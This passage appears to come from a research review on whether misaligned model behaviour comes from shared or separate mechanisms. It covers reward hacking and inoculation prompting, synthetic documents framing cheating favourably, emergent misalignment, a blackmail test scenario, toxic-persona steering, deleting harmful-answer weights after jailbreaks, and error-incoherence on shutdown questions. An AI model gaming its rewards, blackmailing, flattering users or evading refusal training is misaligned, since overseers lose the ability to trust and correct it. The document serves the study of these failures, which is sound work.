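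A given response earns the same score with or without the instruction. But training with the instruction makes the model more likely to cheat when someone has permitted it, while training without the instruction makes it more likely to cheat when nobody has. How either habit carries over to a trading assistant's inbox depends on how the model generalises, not on the reward. The result therefore supports the shared-origin explanation as it applies to generalisation. The comparison is imperfect because an instruction can also change which answers the model writes, for example by making it cheat sooner.

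The technique also works on harmless habits. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in all capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model learned Spanish and almost never used capitals. The same kind of selective learning can therefore occur when nothing in the experiment is faulty or malicious.

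Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model as a whole. The same effect may have weakened training in the teaching version of the insecure-code experiment, and a similar argument may apply to RL. A model that cheats 60% of the time when invited to has less to learn before it always cheats than one that starts at 5%.

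The meaning of the instruction matters, not just the presence of extra words. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented most of the emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded instruction that left out the errors did not. In another experiment, they taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these invented associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them.

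Developers can also describe to the model the person or program scoring it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a small model to check users' answers to one-digit additions. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while endorsing it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the imaginary evaluator was. A label in the prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, they labelled the evaluator as not suggestible at all, a level that hadn't appeared in training. The model endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels.

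The method worked in six of nine runs and failed in the other three, a large difference that the average doesn't show. The labels also let the model learn when honesty would score higher. Without them, if suggestibility was spread evenly over its range, the reward gave no reason to prefer honesty, because endorsing a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it. An inoculation instruction doesn't provide this kind of information, since cheating earns the same score with or without it.

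### Documents that changed what the model said

Inoculation prompting requires control over the training prompts. Jose and Stastny also tested whether developers could protect a model before someone else trained it in an environment with loopholes. They generated about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. One was a magazine article dated 2035 about how researchers had come to value AI systems that exploit their own specifications. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary pretraining text, then put it through the same RL.

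The documents clearly changed the model's answers about reward hacking. It described reward hacking favourably, even when told that its recent training had been false, and it maintained this view in a debate with another model more often than the original model did. It also gave higher ratings to examples of the same kind of cheating that RL would reward. If cheating spreads to other behaviour because the model regards it as wrong, these changes should have protected the model.

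After RL, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five cheating runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, the actual division gives the largest difference in favour of the document group. The p-value is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008, the smallest possible with groups of these sizes.

Part of the gap existed before RL. The documents alone raised the rate of misconduct in the blackmail scenario from about zero to about 90%, which added 0.09 to the score, an average of ten numbers. Jose and Stastny are not sure why, and note that critics have called this kind of scenario unrealistic. Without that scenario, the documents raised the score only from 0.265 to 0.298. RL with open loopholes then added 0.134, about four times as much as it had added to the original Llama. With the loopholes closed,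 RL added 0.036. The documents therefore seem to have done some harm directly and also made the effects of learning to cheat worse.

The model with the documents also learned to cheat sooner, within 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run. This probably doesn't explain its higher scores. Once every answer to a problem cheats successfully, all the rewards are equal and there is no update. A run that reaches this point early stops learning from its cheating, and misalignment in these runs did stay flat afterwards. A misalignment curve may therefore stop rising only because the rewards no longer change the model, which further complicates the test of growth.

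Jose and Stastny suspect that the model had already learned to associate reward hacking with misalignment in pretraining, that the documents' favourable framing was too weak to break this association, and that repeated discussion of the subject strengthened it. Misalignment before RL rose slightly, rather than falling, when the documents were diluted to 10% or 1% of the mix.

The documents may also not have matched the training. The magazine article praises systems that find a loophole and tell their developers about it, but RL rewarded the model for using loopholes whether or not it reported them. A model that had learned the article's standards could still treat silent cheating as misconduct. Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific shortcuts might have worked better. The model approved of its own cheating, which counts against this explanation unless that approval was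 itself superficial.

A second set of documents was more successful. About 19,000 of them claimed that AI systems which cheat also tend to judge actions by their consequences. Neither these documents nor RL alone made Llama give many more consequentialist reasons when answering ethical questions, but the two together did. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association that shapes later generalisation, but do not easily override an old one. However, they tested only one association of each kind, and the two differ in more than age. The successful test measured the reasons a model gives, which may be easier to change than whether it frames a colleague.

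The failed intervention shows that a model's own account of its values is poor evidence of how it will generalise. It also raises doubts about how long the benefits of good examples in pretraining will last. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI kept much of their advantage after later training. But Jose and Stastny cite a study by OpenAI researchers in which the effects of similar documents often did not last through later training or carry over to more realistic tests.

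### Replications that disagree

Other groups have found a weaker connection between cheating and wider misbehaviour. In 2026 Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with two families of open models, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. Most of their models learned to cheat, but broader misalignment appeared inconsistently and usually at low rates. They also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, and the instruction that asked the model to cheat led to the highest average rate of misalignment.

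This conflicts with Jose and Stastny's result but doesn't refute it. If cheating causes little wider misbehaviour in a model, inoculation has little to prevent. Golechha and colleagues trained only one model with each instruction, and a reply under their post acknowledges that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to say much about inoculation. Jose and Stastny's five runs per condition are stronger evidence, but they cover only one model and one environment.

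Yudelson and Ivanov present the most direct challenge in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b in a wide range of coding environments with loopholes, without hints or preparatory documents. Both models found the loopholes themselves, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before using one. The cheating carried over to some new tasks, including a chess test. But the researchers found almost no wider misbehaviour in conversation or in Anthropic's test scenarios. The models are not simply immune, since both can become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples.

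Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the reverse of inoculation prompting, telling the models in the strongest terms never to cheat while continuing to reward them for it. If permitting cheating prevents it from spreading into other misconduct, prohibiting it might encourage the spread. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, but wider misalignment did not increase. This counts against a simple version of the framing account. The test is limited, though, because the prohibition came only after the models had learned to cheat, and they never mentioned it in their reasoning. If they ignored it, it couldn't have done much to change what they learned.

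However, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) summarises a study in which Jørgenvåg and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in open models through RL, with another language model giving the scores. Rewards that seemed harmless were enough to cause it, and RL had a stronger effect than fine-tuning on the same number of examples. The effect may still be less common than published results suggest. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post wrote that several earlier attempts to produce it through RL had failed and were never published.

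Differences in testing could explain some of the disagreement. Another commenter asked whether Yudelson and Ivanov's models would misbehave if the questions resembled their coding tasks, as happened in the fine-tuning experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. Dubiński and colleagues also report that after further safety training on conversations, the misalignment of Anthropic's models disappeared in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents. A low average score could therefore hide misbehaviour in particular settings, including for Jose and Stastny's inoculated models.

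Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons why inoculation might work better in RL than it did in their own experiments. In RL, a model learns from its own answers and usually from its written reasoning too. When they fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberate falsehoods with an inoculation instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time when that instruction was repeated later. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced this to 3.1%. They also suggest that cheating on a test is less strongly connected with evil in the pretraining text than insecure code or a Nazi persona is, so an instruction can break the connection more easily. They did not test either idea in RL.

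Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model that encounters many kinds of loophole might learn a collection of separate tricks, whereas one that encounters only two or three might learn that it is the sort of assistant that cheats. They also suspect that hints and preparatory documents group the tricks under a single idea, reward hacking, which the model already associates with malicious AI. Jose and Stastny's prompt used that term and described the shortcuts, so their model never had to discover cheating for itself. Training the same model in the same environment with and without the term would show how much of the wider misbehaviour depends on it.

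## Evidence from inside the model: shared or separate machinery

Changing the training data or the reward can show what causes misbehaviour, but not which parts of the network produce it. To find those parts, researchers record or alter the network's internal activity, or delete some of its parameters. If bad behaviour can't be removed without damaging good behaviour, the two probably share machinery. Researchers studying image classifiers debated a similar question in 2019.

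### Features that fool image classifiers

An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to a category such as "dog" or "aeroplane". An attacker can make an accurate classifier call a dog an aeroplane by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a classifier is easy to fool because it relies on patterns that really do predict the category. Many researchers had previously treated such errors as aberrations, caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the very large number of pixels.

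They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y f(x) > 0

and robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the most damaging small change δ to every picture:

average of the lowest possible y f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose the shape of an animal's ears has an average of 0.8 and a faint texture in its fur has an average of 0.3. If an attacker can shift the ear feature by at most 0.1 and the texture feature by at most 0.5, the worst-case averages are 0.7 and −0.2. The texture therefore helps with ordinary photographs but points to the wrong category in altered ones. The usual training loss has no term for robustness, so the model learns to use both features.

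To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered each picture in a training set until an ordinary classifier put it in a different category, then relabelled it with that category. In one version, the new label followed a fixed rule, so that every cat, for example, was labelled "deer". To a person, all the labels looked wrong. The researchers trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

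A classifier that had learned from the visible animals would have labelled cats as deer and failed the test. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) cites the new classifier's accuracy from the original results as 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten categories. The faint alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the category in ordinary photographs. At run time, the same features lead the classifier to label some pictures correctly and others incorrectly.

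Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that mainly contained the features used by a robust classifier. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier that was much harder to fool. They had changed only the data, so the weakness did not come from a fault in the update rule.

Nakkiran replied that some adversarial examples are bugs. He altered pictures so that they fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still classified them correctly. The pictures fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Pictures altered in the usual way fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his own alterations, the new classifier classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. These alterations exploited quirks of a single network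 and contained almost nothing another network could learn from.

He also showed that corrupted data can make a network easy to fool, a result that fits the malfunction explanation well. He trained a network to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with some noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. After it had learned almost every label, including the wrong ones, a tiny change to the pixels was enough to flip its answer on nearly every test picture.

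Ilyas and colleagues agreed in their reply that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They had claimed only that fixing the bugs would not remove the examples that exploit useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still draws this distinction. It uses "adversarial bugs" to mean the blind spots of a particular set of weights.

Other researchers have questioned how distinct the fragile features are from the robust ones. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the experiment to faint traces of robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same patterns as robust ones. If so, correct and incorrect classifications share even more machinery than the original experiment suggested.

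### The toxic persona feature

The features in a language model are harder to find. At each layer, the model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large stock:

a ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here a is the model's activity, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each z is the strength of that direction on the current text. The autoencoder learns to make the sum closely approximate a while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers call the directions features and interpret each one by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

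For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text. They then gave GPT-4o 44 questions before and after fine-tuning it on incorrect answers, and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen. They tested whether strengthening each of 1,000 features with large increases made the original model misbehave, and identified the ten with the strongest effects.

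This kind of intervention is called steering. The researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activity as it writes:

a_new = a + s d

A positive s raises the feature and a negative s lowers it.

The most influential feature responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, such as a German airman boasting about firing on a crowd and a scheming character in fan fiction. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising it made the original GPT-4o, which had received no harmful fine-tuning, answer like a comically evil character. Lowering it almost eliminated misbehaviour in models fine-tuned on insecure code, but had a smaller effect in those fine-tuned on bad legal advice.

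Steering the feature had an effect in both directions, which is good evidence that it helps cause the misbehaviour rather than merely accompanying it. But steering is crude, and OpenAI acknowledges that some steered answers made no sense or broke off abruptly. The researchers limited its strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

The toxic persona feature also produces only some kinds of misbehaviour. Raising it led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, though a satire feature could produce such errors. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm, and no single feature's effect matched the pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model.

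These results fit the persona account of how misbehaviour spreads. They also support the shared-origin explanation for the model's internal machinery, because the misbehaviour draws on a feature the model had already learned in order to predict ordinary text. Knowing how murderers talk also helps a model write a convincing one for a novelist. But these results don't show that the feature contributes to honest advice about a business plan. Researchers could test the sharing more directly by reducing the feature's activity and checking which wanted abilities get worse, starting with writing villains.

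The choice of method may also favour this result. The autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text, so it is well suited to finding old features that have become stronger. If fine-tuning had built a new mechanism, the autoencoder might have represented it poorly or missed it.

The feature can reveal changes that ordinary tests miss. It became noticeably stronger when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. The model began giving misaligned answers when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. An all-or-nothing fault would not produce this gradual change, though a fault that corrupted more and more of the data could.

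### Repair with a small number of good examples

The OpenAI researchers also tried to reverse the misalignment by further training the GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code, this time on secure code. After about 120 examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers. (The paper's summary table gives 200, and its abstract "a few hundred".) Training on a similar number of correct answers about health reduced misalignment to 0.5%.

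A few hundred examples could hardly teach a model good behaviour from scratch, so the harmful training probably left most of the machinery for it intact and changed how readily the model used it. Widespread damage to the network is therefore an unlikely explanation for emergent misalignment, but the training data, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong, could still be a cause.

The health result looks like a positive result on the test of spread, because narrow good examples improved the model's behaviour on other subjects. However, GPT-4o had behaved well before the researchers trained it on insecure code, so the health examples may only have restored its earlier behaviour. This objection applies less to the experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues, because their model had received little safety training.

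The repair was also incomplete. The model that received health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one that received secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fallen to their original level after 180 training steps. Dubiński and colleagues similarly found that some misbehaviour remained after 10,000 good examples when the prompts resembled the harmful training data.

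### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

The strongest evidence for separate machinery comes from a different behaviour, which is answering dangerous requests. Developers train models to refuse these requests, but people can get around the refusals with jailbreaks. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that a model needs to write a harmful answer once it no longer refuses.

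They collected 412 harmful requests with answers from a jailbroken copy of the model, and calculated a score for every weight W:

score = W × ∂L/∂W

L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the harmful answer. Setting a weight W to zero changes L by roughly minus the weight's score. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 has a score of 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1, so deleting it raises L by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. If the slope is +0.2, deleting the weight makes the harmful answer more likely, so the method keeps it.

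Some weights with strongly negative scores might matter just as much for harmless tasks. The researchers therefore ran a similar calculation on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, ignoring the sign of the score, and left the weights that mattered most for these unchanged. They set the rest of the highest-ranked harmful weights to zero.

The method deleted about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average harmfulness of jailbroken answers fell from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

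Different kinds of harmful answer share some machinery. When Orgad and colleagues chose weights using only requests for malicious software, deleting those weights also made the model much worse at producing hate speech and instructions for physical violence. They had removed any request that belonged to both the category used to choose the weights and the category used for testing.

The method spares the weights that harmless tasks need, but this doesn't guarantee a clean separation for every ability. The researchers checked this by using the same procedure to look for weights behind factual knowledge. Deleting those weights made the model worse at trivia, but its ability to write harmful answers also declined roughly in proportion.

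But the control covers only one very general ability. Writing poetry or speaking French might be as separable from the model's other abilities as harmful answers are, and Orgad and colleagues do not claim that harmfulness is unique. They found that refusal, which developers want, also depends on its own weights. Deleting the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers disabled it, whereas they found no comparably narrow band of layers for harmful answers. If desired behaviour can also have its own weights, then having separate weights is not a sign of malfunction.

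The separation from harmless behaviour was also incomplete. Most abilities survived the deletion, but those closest to the harmful behaviour suffered. Llama refused 70.1% of harmless requests for financial advice, up from 2.3% before the deletion. Two Qwen models usually still answered, but often apologised first. When asked whether requests were harmful, Llama wrongly said yes to 32% of harmless ones, up from 2%.

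The deletion did not erase the models' knowledge of harm. With its refusals bypassed, Llama could still explain why a request was dangerous, and its explanations averaged 4.2 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.6 before the deletion. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the ability to write harmful answers, although some of the new answers had the right format but little useful content. The deleted weights therefore helped turn knowledge into answers, but did not store all of it.

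### How training creates the separation

Orgad and colleagues found that, in most models that have only been pretrained, the parts that produce harmful answers are weakly separated from the parts that support other abilities. If harmful answers came from a faulty component, we might expect that component to be distinct from the start. The researchers compared models by how far they could reduce harmfulness without losing more than ten percentage points of accuracy on trivia. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction was 57.2% in the pretrained version and 94.9% in the version that had also received alignment training.

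Two pretrained Qwen models seem to contradict this pattern because they separated well, but both already refused many harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues suspect the models' pretraining data included examples of refusal.

The researchers could look more closely at Olmo 3, an open model, because its developers released copies from successive stages of training. The table shows the largest reductions in harmfulness within the same limit on lost accuracy. For the last column, the researchers also disabled refusals, but only in copies from the later stages.

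| Latest stage of Olmo 3's training | Reduction in harmfulness | Reduction with refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Further training on selected text | 54.7% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| RL | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After fine-tuning on example answers, deleting the weights mostly made the model more likely to refuse, and much of the benefit disappeared when refusals were disabled. The deeper separation between the weights used for good and bad answers appeared only after the model was trained to prefer good answers over bad ones. This may be because that training favours changes that make bad answers less likely without affecting good ones.

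The comparison can't establish that this stage was responsible, because each later copy had also received more training overall. Model size also matters. In the Qwen family, Orgad and colleagues found no useful separation at 1.5 billion parameters and the clearest separation at 14 and 32 billion. They say a controlled experiment is needed to identify the cause. But if alignment training does create the separation, then training that worked as intended produced the distinct machinery.

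The deleted weights are also only a small part of what produces a harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues found that the model collapsed when they kept only those weights and deleted all the others. Most harmful answers depend on these weights, but the weights can't produce any harmful answer on their own. A harmful answer also needs the grammar and general knowledge that the model uses for everything else.

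There is also no single set of weights for misbehaviour in general. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights behind emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, and used the fine-tuned model's answers to score the weights. They then deleted the highest-scoring weights from the original model, again sparing those needed for ordinary tasks, and repeated the fine-tuning.

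The model still learned to give bad advice on the chosen subject, but it misbehaved much less on others. Deleting weights chosen using one subject often reduced the spread of misbehaviour from another, which suggests that the spread depends on shared parts. Deleting the weights behind harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. This matches the earlier finding by Betley and colleagues that giving harmful answers and emergent misalignment are different behaviours. Explaining both as malfunctions would require at least two faults.

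### Why separate parts need not have separate causes

Orgad and colleagues compare their method to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a part of the brain does from the abilities a person loses when it is damaged. If damage to one area impairs reading but not speech, and damage to another does the opposite, the two abilities depend on at least partly different tissue. Orgad and colleagues found this pattern, called a double dissociation, in their models. They could impair the models' ability to produce harmful answers without removing refusal, and remove refusal without impairing that ability.

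A double dissociation shows how a system is organised now, but not how it came to be that way. Suppose an injury leaves a woman unable to swear but otherwise fluent. Her swearing must have depended on tissue that the rest of her speech can do without. But she probably learned both swearing and polite speech by listening to the people around her, so the separate tissue doesn't mean she learned to swear because something had gone wrong in her brain.

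The same can happen in a simple model. Suppose one weight affects the model's answer only when a user shares a poem, and another only when a user shares a business plan. The probability of praise is 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is the relevant weight. Both weights start at zero, so praise is 50% likely. Users reward praise in both situations, and RL raises both weights to 2, which makes praise 88% likely. The developers wanted encouragement for poets and candour about business plans, so they delete the business-plan weight. Praise for plans falls back to 50%, and praise for poems stays at 88%. The wanted and unwanted praise used separate machinery, although the same update rule and the same kind of user feedback produced both.

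Misbehaviour can also share machinery with desired behaviour when the training signal is faulty, so we can't judge the signal by whether the machinery is shared. In the earlier example of the crashed accuracy score, a real fault produced flattery that may have relied on the machinery of ordinary friendliness. Similarly, in the toxic persona experiments, the researchers deliberately supplied bad data, and the resulting misbehaviour drew on features that GPT-4o already had.

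Describing a model's internal parts can still make it seem established that one of them has malfunctioned. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) gave models pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differed by only a few words. While a model processed the harmful prompt, they replaced the activity in one part of the network with the activity recorded for the harmless one, then measured how far the next-word prediction moved towards the harmless case. They found the largest effect in the late layers, especially in components called MLP blocks, and attributed harmful content to "failures" in those blocks.

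The measurement shows how much a block contributes to the difference between two predictions. That isn't enough to call the block's behaviour a failure, because a broken block could give the same result as one that was doing exactly what it had learned to do. We would also need some account of what the block was supposed to do. The measurement may not isolate harmful content either, because a model that refuses a harmful prompt also predicts a different next word from one that answers a harmless prompt.

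Internal evidence is more useful for tracing origins when researchers know when a mechanism appeared. The toxic persona feature responds to pretraining text and was available before the harmful fine-tuning, so that fine-tuning did not have to create it. In the copies of Olmo 3, the machinery for harmful answers became more separate as training continued. To find out why, researchers could train one of the earlier copies in two separate runs of equal length, one on preferences about harm and the other on preferences about something harmless, such as writing style. Alignment training would be the likely cause if only the preferences about harm produced the separation. If both runs produced it, the cause might be further training of almost any kind.

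## Measuring whether errors are systematic or random

Without seeing inside a model, a researcher can still ask it the same question many times and check whether it goes wrong in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI* to find out whether models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. The idea comes from an essay by one of the team, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who observed that people who fear misaligned AI tend to assume it will single-mindedly pursue the wrong goal, whereas humans, though intelligent, are often a "hot mess" of conflicting aims.

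Erratic failures look like malfunctions, while consistent ones look more like something the model learned. Measuring whether errors are systematic or random helps explain where misaligned behaviour comes from only if these impressions are right.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a model writes the same program many times, and each version faces the same ten tests. Let y be 1 if a version passes a test and 0 if it fails, and let ȳ be the share of versions that pass that test. Averaged over tests and versions, the error splits into two parts:

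error = average of (1 − ȳ)² + average of (y − ȳ)² = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical result is from a pass, and variance measures how much individual attempts differ from the typical result. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Model A always passes the same seven tests and fails the other three. Model B passes each test with a probability of 0.7.

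| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.7 |

Both models fail 30% of the tests, but only Model B can pass all ten by trying again. If its results on the ten tests are independent, each attempt has about a 3% chance of passing them all, and 30 attempts have a 58% chance of producing at least one program that does.

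When an outcome is either right or wrong and the model gets it wrong with probability p, the error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is 1 − p.

Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied the random sampling of its output, and sometimes the examples in its prompt before the question. Their decomposition therefore describes a trained model's behaviour at run time, whereas the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors discussed earlier describe how far training falls short.

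### Longer attempts and larger models

The study covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The researchers used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems with automatic tests, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question. On one disconnection question, which they chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt.

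Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning and, on programming problems, with the number of actions it took. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more than the median amount of reasoning were much less consistent than shorter ones, but about equally accurate. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer when it happens to get confused.

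Model size had a less regular effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Larger models in Gemma 3, another open family, also made less consistent errors on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 did not show this trend.

Averaging several answers reduced incoherence, as theory predicts, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. With Model B's figures, averaging seven answers would cut the variance from 0.21 to 0.03 and the incoherence from 0.7 to 0.25. However, averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

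The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks got closer to that point, and their bias fell faster than their variance, so their incoherence rose. The networks always chose the most likely next digit, so two runs from the same starting point would have been identical. The researchers instead measured variance across 4,096 different starting points. A high incoherence score here means that the network's errors varied in size and direction depending on where it started, not that it behaved randomly.

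Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing goals nobody trained it to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### Whether larger models are less coherent

The claim about size attracted the most criticism. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the results mixed at best and pointed out that larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent on four of the five groups of questions. One of the researchers replied that the relationship is complex, but two of the three settings in their main comparison showed a robust link between intelligence and incoherence.

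Those two settings provide the paper's weakest evidence on this point. One is the experiment with small networks, and the other is a survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Neither measured the errors of a working language model.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic problem with how Hägele and colleagues score multiple-choice questions. Hägele and colleagues use logarithms instead of squares and combine a model's attempts with a geometric mean, which puts almost all its weight on the most common answer when each attempt is a single letter. Graham and colleagues made up some sets of nine answers and scored them with the original code. The last column gives the scores that squares would produce for the same answers.

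| Correct answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Score with logarithms | Score with squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the combined answer is correct, so the bias is almost zero and the single mistake counts entirely as variance. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore gets a higher score than one that answers at random. Using squares instead of logarithms also gives the first row a higher score than the last, but the gap is smaller.

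The same arithmetic can make incoherence rise as a model improves. Over a set of questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 20 questions out of 100, and on another 20 it is usually right but errs 30% of the time. Its score is 6/26, or 0.23. A larger model is always wrong on 5 questions and errs 30% of the time on 15, so its score is 4.5/9.5, or 0.47. The larger model changes its answer less often and makes fewer mistakes, but its score is about twice as high.

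Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families. The original figures can still be correct, because larger models can contradict themselves less often overall while inconsistency accounts for a larger share of their remaining errors. But those figures don't support the unqualified claim that larger models behave less coherently.

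The researchers have accepted part of this criticism. In a reply under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of them suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. They also revised their blog post to say that they measure the make-up of errors, not their number. The difference matters for safety. The critical post describes a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, and questions why its high incoherence should reassure anyone. The research team replied that such a model would at least be unlikely to pursue the same unwanted goal across attempts, unless its training had directly rewarded that goal.

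### Newer agents

Later studies have taken related measurements in other models, though none of the three described here repeats the original calculation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents which can solve a task often fail to do so consistently. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which covers 11 model families, suggests an explanation. Successful attempts at a task tend to use tools in a similar way, and random word choices can gradually move an agent away from that pattern. If these small departures accumulate, longer attempts should vary more, as Hägele and colleagues found.

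*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, seems to suggest that errors are more systematic than random. The researchers gave agents matched tasks with and without added hazards, then counted the tasks that the hazards made an agent fail on every attempt and those they made it fail only sometimes. They tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, four times on each task, and for every model the hazards caused more consistent failures than occasional ones. But four attempts are too few to identify consistent failure reliably, since an agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail all four 41% of the time.

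An agent can also fail on every attempt but in a different way each time. Model B from the earlier example fails at least one test in about 97% of its attempts. Its error-incoherence is 0.7 when a researcher scores each test separately, but only 0.03 when the researcher records just whether the whole program passes. Studies that score whole tasks and studies that score individual tests can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same agents.

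### What inconsistency can show about origin

Most of the errors in these studies are wrong answers to hard questions. They reflect a lack of ability, so they aren't misaligned behaviour as defined earlier. The measure also doesn't separate learned misbehaviour from faults, a distinction that could have made it useful here.

A model might cheat on a random 30% of its attempts because training rewarded cheating. If honest work is the target, its error-incoherence is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, the same as Model B's. Any rare, unpredictable misbehaviour will have high error-incoherence, whatever caused it.

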